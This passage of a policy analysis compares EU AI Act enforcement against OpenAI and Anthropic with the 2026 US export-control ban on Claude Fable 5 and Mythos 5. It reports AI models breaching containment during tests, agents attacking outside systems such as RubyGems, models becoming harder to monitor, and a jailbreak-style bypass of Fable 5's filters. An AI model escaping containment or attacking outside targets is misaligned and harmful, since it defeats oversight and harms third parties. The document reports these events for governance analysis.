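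On 11 September Regnier said it was high time for developers to "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. He was threatening to use the harshest measure in the Act when the office had only asked questions. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had meanwhile obtained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. These tests can measure how well the models hack, but they provide little evidence of how carefully the two companies contained them in July.

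OpenAI and Anthropic had also given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Constantin. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, shows that the Commission had asked both companies about the incidents by 9 October.

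The office's follow-up questions are the best clue to what the documents lacked. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments, safety and security.

There was good reason to request a complete count, because Anthropic's first search of its records had missed an incident from January. Effects within the EU would make it easier for the Commission to justify acting against American companies over tests they ran elsewhere.

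The formal requests also gave the office more leverage than voluntary documents did, because it can fine a developer for a misleading answer and can evaluate the model if an answer is insufficient.

On 9 October Virkkunen met the Scientific Panel in a special session. The panel discussed loss of control, the monitoring of models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. Its members then contributed questions to the requests. Uuk, citing the news site Rapporteur, writes that in November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

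The panel helped shape the inquiry without issuing a formal alert, which would have given the office two weeks to decide what to do. Because the panel only advised, the office could set its own pace, and the special session took place ten weeks after both incidents became public.

If the Commission opens formal proceedings, it will have a clear basis for a fine but will no longer be able to order interim measures, though it could still order a restriction or withdrawal. Losing interim measures may not matter much in these two cases, since the Commission has not used them in four months, but it would matter if one of the companies had another serious incident while its case was open.

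### Whether the Act covers models under test

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the AI Act did not apply to what happened in July. The Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market or in service, but it does cover testing in real-world conditions.

On the narrow reading of the Act, the incidents fall within the exemption. The OpenAI models were unreleased, and an escape does not put a model on the market, because nobody has offered it to a customer. The incidents were also not clearly real-world testing, which the Act defines as temporarily trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, because neither company intended its models to attack strangers.

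Supporters of the broad reading argue from the law's purpose. Uuk told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and starts operating in the real world. The principle is appealing, but a court would also need to find support for it in the Act's text.

One possible basis comes from the Commission, which told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market. The Act's preamble gives this some support, because it exempts purely internal uses only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that relies on an unreleased model to write the code for its products might well be covered, but this is harder to argue for a single security test.

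A better basis may be the duty to assess risk. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that the duty starts only when the particular model goes on sale, and that the developer must then review how it was built.

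The exemption may not apply equally to the two companies. It covers only what happens before a model reaches the market, so it would not protect Anthropic if any of the Claude models involved were already on sale.

Another difficulty for the Commission is that both companies' incidents happened before 2 August, when it gained the power to impose fines. The duties already applied, but a company would probably argue that it cannot be fined for conduct that carried no fine at the time. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show a failure that continued after that date, such as a risk assessment that the company never corrected. The answers to its questions about what each company has changed could provide that evidence.

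Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain its reading of the Act now. The Commission plans to decide case by case, which he told MLex was "not enough for legal certainty". If the exemption covers such incidents, he thinks the EU should update the Act. Deciding case by case helps the Commission avoid a general statement that it might regret, but it leaves the next developer unsure whether it must report an escape during a test. The EU could remove that doubt by basing the reporting duty on a model's abilities and its access to outside systems, whether or not the model is for sale.

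Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, doubts that the Act is strong enough even where it applies. He was wrong to tell MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are the limit of its power, because Article 93 gives the Commission the power to restrict models. His practical point is better, since a restriction may achieve little if people in the EU can still reach the model over the internet, and it would not stop a company from testing an unreleased model in California.

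### Complaints, whistleblowers and three dismissals

Most of what the public knows about the July incidents comes from the companies whose models caused them. November's open letter to EU leaders called for the EU to verify such companies' claims. Uuk reports that the groups behind the letter also asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

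Information can also come from people outside a company's management. In September, researchers published an account of an attack that OpenAI agents had carried out in May on RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. An office that relied only on what developers chose to announce could easily have missed the attack.

Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission has opened a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work in technology companies and a separate complaint tool for users. Companies that build products on a model have their own form. The three groups are likely to notice different things. A company building on a model can report that the developer withheld documentation, but only an insider would know that the developer's managers had ignored a warning about a test environment. Because the whistleblower tool is confidential, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has used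 it in these cases.

Employees who pass on information may also lose their jobs. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the researcher had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

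Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Even on OpenAI's account, the case shows that a researcher who regularly deals with an outside evaluator can come into conflict with the company over what to share and how. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, colleagues may now say less to evaluators, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

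A confidential channel to the AI Office avoids some of this risk, because the employer need not know who used it. In a small team, though, a manager may guess who reported a particular fact. EU law forbids retaliation against people who report breaches of the AI Act, but this would be hard to enforce for a researcher employed in San Francisco. The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, as Fortune notes. That may be safer for an employee than volunteering information, since officials choose the questions and the company knows it has to cooperate.

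### The pace of the Digital Services Act

The Commission has enforced a new technology law against large American companies before. Its powers over the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act, which covers matters such as illegal content and advertising, began in August 2023. Its first case was against X, the social network formerly called Twitter. The Commission announced each step at the time, so the two sequences can be compared day by day:

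| Step | Digital Services Act: X | AI Act: OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Powers begin | 25 August 2023 | 2 August 2026 |
| First request for information | 12 October 2023 (day 48) | 24 August 2026 (day 22), though perhaps not to these two companies |
| Formal proceedings | 18 December 2023 (day 115) | None by 4 December 2026 (day 124) |
| Preliminary findings | 12 July 2024 (day 322) | None |
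| Fine | 5 December 2025 (day 833), €120 million | None |

The AI Office sent its first questions in less than half the time, and to far more companies. It has since fallen slightly behind. If it opens proceedings by the end of January, it will have taken up to six months, compared with just under four for X. A two-month gap is not alarming, because officials could see much of the evidence against X on the site, whereas the AI Office has to get most of its evidence from the companies. It also first has to deal with an unsettled question about the research exemption.

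Politics may have made the Commission more careful. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another digital law, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay a "very big price", Soares reports. Losing its first AI case in court would hurt the Commission more than a short delay. Staffing is another likely reason for its caution, since the 38 extra posts the Commission proposed for the office still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

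Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to "set the tone for years". She wanted the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. The office instead began with more than 30 companies, then narrowed its attention to two after the incidents. Officials will have learned from the broad start which companies had done the basic paperwork, but a small team also had many answers to read while the more urgent inquiry was under way.

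The requests may already have influenced developers, but this would be hard to prove. Anthropic announced its security changes a week after the first requests went out, but it had begun them earlier that month. Better evidence would be a change that a company made because of a specific question from the AI Office. The replies might contain an example, but they are confidential.

If the office took as long as the Commission did in the X case, it would impose its first fine in November 2028. By then, both companies would have replaced the models involved many times. The Digital Services Act also offers a faster precedent. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself within days. By August, TikTok had promised not to bring them back, and the Commission had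 made that promise legally binding. The AI Act allows the same kind of settlement. OpenAI or Anthropic could promise, for example, to cut off internet access during dangerous tests. The office would still need to check whether the company was keeping its promise.

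## How the United States government restricted models in 2026

Ten weeks before the AI Office sent its first questions, the United States government forced two models off the market. They had been released three days earlier. No federal unit had legal powers designed for such a case. The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology to foreigners.

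### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI ten days earlier. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for developers whose models exceed a threshold on the benchmark.

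Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give officials access to it for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose "trusted partners" who get it early. In the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public could wait much longer. Some summaries, including King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, instead say the 30 days come before public release.

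The NSA's director decides which models are covered. The Federation of American Scientists objected that one official both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check. The director must consult several other officials, but they all work for the same president.

The order doesn't mention CAISI and gives the Commerce Department only a consultative role, through the head of CAISI's parent agency. A week later, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told a Commerce Department testing body, evidently CAISI, to stop publishing assessments of leading models. CAISI still published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so the instruction either didn't last or didn't cover foreign models.

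The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the order invokes no statute and so could not lawfully have created such a requirement. The disclaimer limits only that section, and no developer can enforce the order in court. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export controls.

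### Eighteen days under export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong filters against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

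Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

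Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company stood to benefit from that result, but Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert interviewed in Tech Policy Press' *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, also said that many public models could do what Amazon's method made Fable 5 do.

It is unclear who in the government assessed the Amazon report. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had conducted a review and that the law did not require one. Yet the government had technical knowledge to draw on. Anthropic says it worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that CAISI tested both the original safeguards and a later version and agreed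 that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so if Anthropic has described its view accurately, the department banned a model whose safeguards its own testers rated highly.

The department published no standard for when a bypass justifies a ban. Anthropic argued that if every model were recalled over one narrow bypass, frontier developers would have to stop all new releases. It then began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a bypass on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's bypass would score low on the first point, which is unsurprising because Anthropic proposed the scale after the ban. Even so, an agreed scale would have given Anthropic and the department specific criteria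 to argue over.

Daily negotiations ended the ban. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", the risks of technology reaching people who should not have it, and that Lutnick himself determined that the safeguards were appropriate.

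Four days later he lifted the remaining controls based on commitments from Anthropic, but reserved the right to reimpose the controls, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Both models returned on 1 July. Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for government tests. Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation. The promises closely match the aims of the voluntary framework, but the company made them while it was under a ban or just after one was lifted.

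### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly sends such letters about sales of chip equipment to particular buyers in China. A letter covering every foreigner was unprecedented.

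The legal basis was weak in two places, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Lutnick cited a rule on military intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia and China, but the letter did not explain what such users could do with the models. He also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which fits better.

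The other weakness is that someone who types a question and reads the answer may not have received an export. Inside the United States, giving a foreigner access counts as an export only if it involves a "release" of technology, and a user of Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But the rules on releases inside the country exclude finished software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay therefore concludes that the possibility of copying is probably not enough to make an answer a release.

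No court decided whether the ban was lawful before it ended. Anthropic had no hearing beforehand and chose to comply and negotiate. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, but the controls it challenged ended a week later. The export control statute also exempts these decisions from the ordinary law on court review of federal agencies, which leaves companies fewer grounds to challenge them. A lawsuit would also have taken longer than a new filter, which mattered to a developer losing sales every day.

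### GPT-5.6 and the dispute over licensing

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, saying that the government had asked it to. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the partners as government-approved, but in its announcement OpenAI said only that it had told the government who they were. The company said it did not believe this process "should become the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

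OpenAI had even less to appeal against than Anthropic. Officials had made a request rather than a formal decision, so they had no published test for the model to pass and no deadline to finish.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal website Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He asks which models it covers, who can read the framework, and whether developers may share models with other governments. He had made the argument at greater length in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He wrote that the government now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it, although no single step created a licence. OpenAI could in theory have refused the request, but it had seen Anthropic lose two products two weeks earlier.

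The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank that often criticizes the president. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion the day GPT-5.6 launched.

The administration maintains that the framework is voluntary. The White House said that it was not overseeing models, because "that level of government overreach" would harm free speech and innovation. The administration is right that no published rule requires developers to ask for permission. The Anthropic case was also a recall, which a government can order without a licensing system. GPT-5.6 is better evidence for Conner, since its developer held back a finished model until officials agreed. Two cases in one month show that the government can obtain a delay when it wants one, but not that every developer now needs its approval. The administration's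 best evidence would be a developer that released a comparable model without asking and suffered no consequences.

Some critics suspect that the ban was another attempt to punish Anthropic, a view that appears in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, after a dispute over military uses of Claude. The request to OpenAI, which was on better terms with the government, suggests that punishment wasn't the only motive. Without published criteria, though, neither Anthropic nor officials can show whether the government treated the company differently.

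### A framework that few people can read

The White House said it had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents or who had seen them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). According to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, only participating companies can read it, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that officials mostly left developers of open models out of the preview. A small company cannot prepare for the review if only its larger competitors have seen the rules.

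Five senators wrote to the administration about AI oversight on 3 August, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, requested records four days later and then sued. In September it agreed to narrow its request. On 30 October the White House's cyber office replied that it was withholding all 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages. The records include a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

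The office claimed exemptions for that document covering classified material, material protected by other laws, and privileged communications within the government. The last exemption is hard to justify if companies have read the document. Classification is easier to defend for the benchmark, since a list of dangerous hacking tasks could help attackers, than for procedures such as how long a review lasts and how a developer can contest the result.

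The administration had asked American developers not to give AISI new models before release, but reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph. This may answer one of Conner's questions. While the request stood, the American government had discouraged developers from getting a second opinion from the best-staffed government tester. In November, OpenAI gave AISI an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

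### Speed, secrecy and intelligence

The America First Policy Institute, which is close to the administration, defends the June order. It argues that developers had already begun to give trusted defenders early access to their models, and that the order standardises this while letting the government protect critical infrastructure.

There is also a reasonable case for acting quickly and in secret. A model that greatly helps hackers could do serious damage within days, and Lutnick's letter took effect immediately. Developers can't train a model to pass a benchmark they have never seen. The NSA also knows things that CAISI or an outside expert probably doesn't, such as which unpatched flaws foreign hackers are already exploiting.

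The public record of the June ban shows little sign of these advantages. A private company's report triggered the ban, and nobody has disclosed any intelligence behind the decision. Anthropic lists a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, among those that could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners did not deny them that ability. The ban also took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to defend networks. The government may have had better reasons that it could not reveal, but a court or a congressional committee could have examined those in private.

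The ban may also do lasting harm. RANE, a risk consultancy, warned that such restrictions could slow American developers and help Chinese ones. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that, until Congress acts, developers can lose a flagship product with little warning.

### Compared with the European Union

| | United States, June 2026 | European Union, since August 2026 |
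|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export control law, in a new and doubtful use | AI Act, which expressly allows restriction and withdrawal |
| Published criteria | None | General tests in the Act and detail in the Code of Practice |
| Time to act | Three days after release | Interim measures possible in urgent cases, but none by early December |
| Reasons given | None in the first letter; "diversion risks" two weeks later | Legal basis and purpose with each request; preliminary findings before a fine |

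The EU looks better than it should in this comparison because the Commission has not yet restricted a model and so has not had to defend its reasons in a hard case. Anthropic could not have learned much from the Commission's test for withdrawal, "necessary and appropriate", about how serious a bypass has to be. In June the Commission did not yet have that power. It had instead negotiated with Anthropic for access to the earlier Mythos model, and it confirmed the agreement the day before Trump signed his order, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Europeans then lost access to Fable 5 because of a letter from the US government.

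### Proposals in Congress

Conner accepts that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate and that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model. He wants Congress to make any such power temporary, require the government to disclose its use, let companies challenge its use in court, and perhaps give itself the power to overrule the decision. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

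By August members of Congress had introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which Conner describes as early attempts to deal with some of these problems. The House bill would instead establish CAISI in law. But CAISI already existed in June, and the commerce secretary did not have to ask for its opinion before he acted. A law could require him to obtain CAISI's written assessment before acting or, in an emergency, within a few days of the order.
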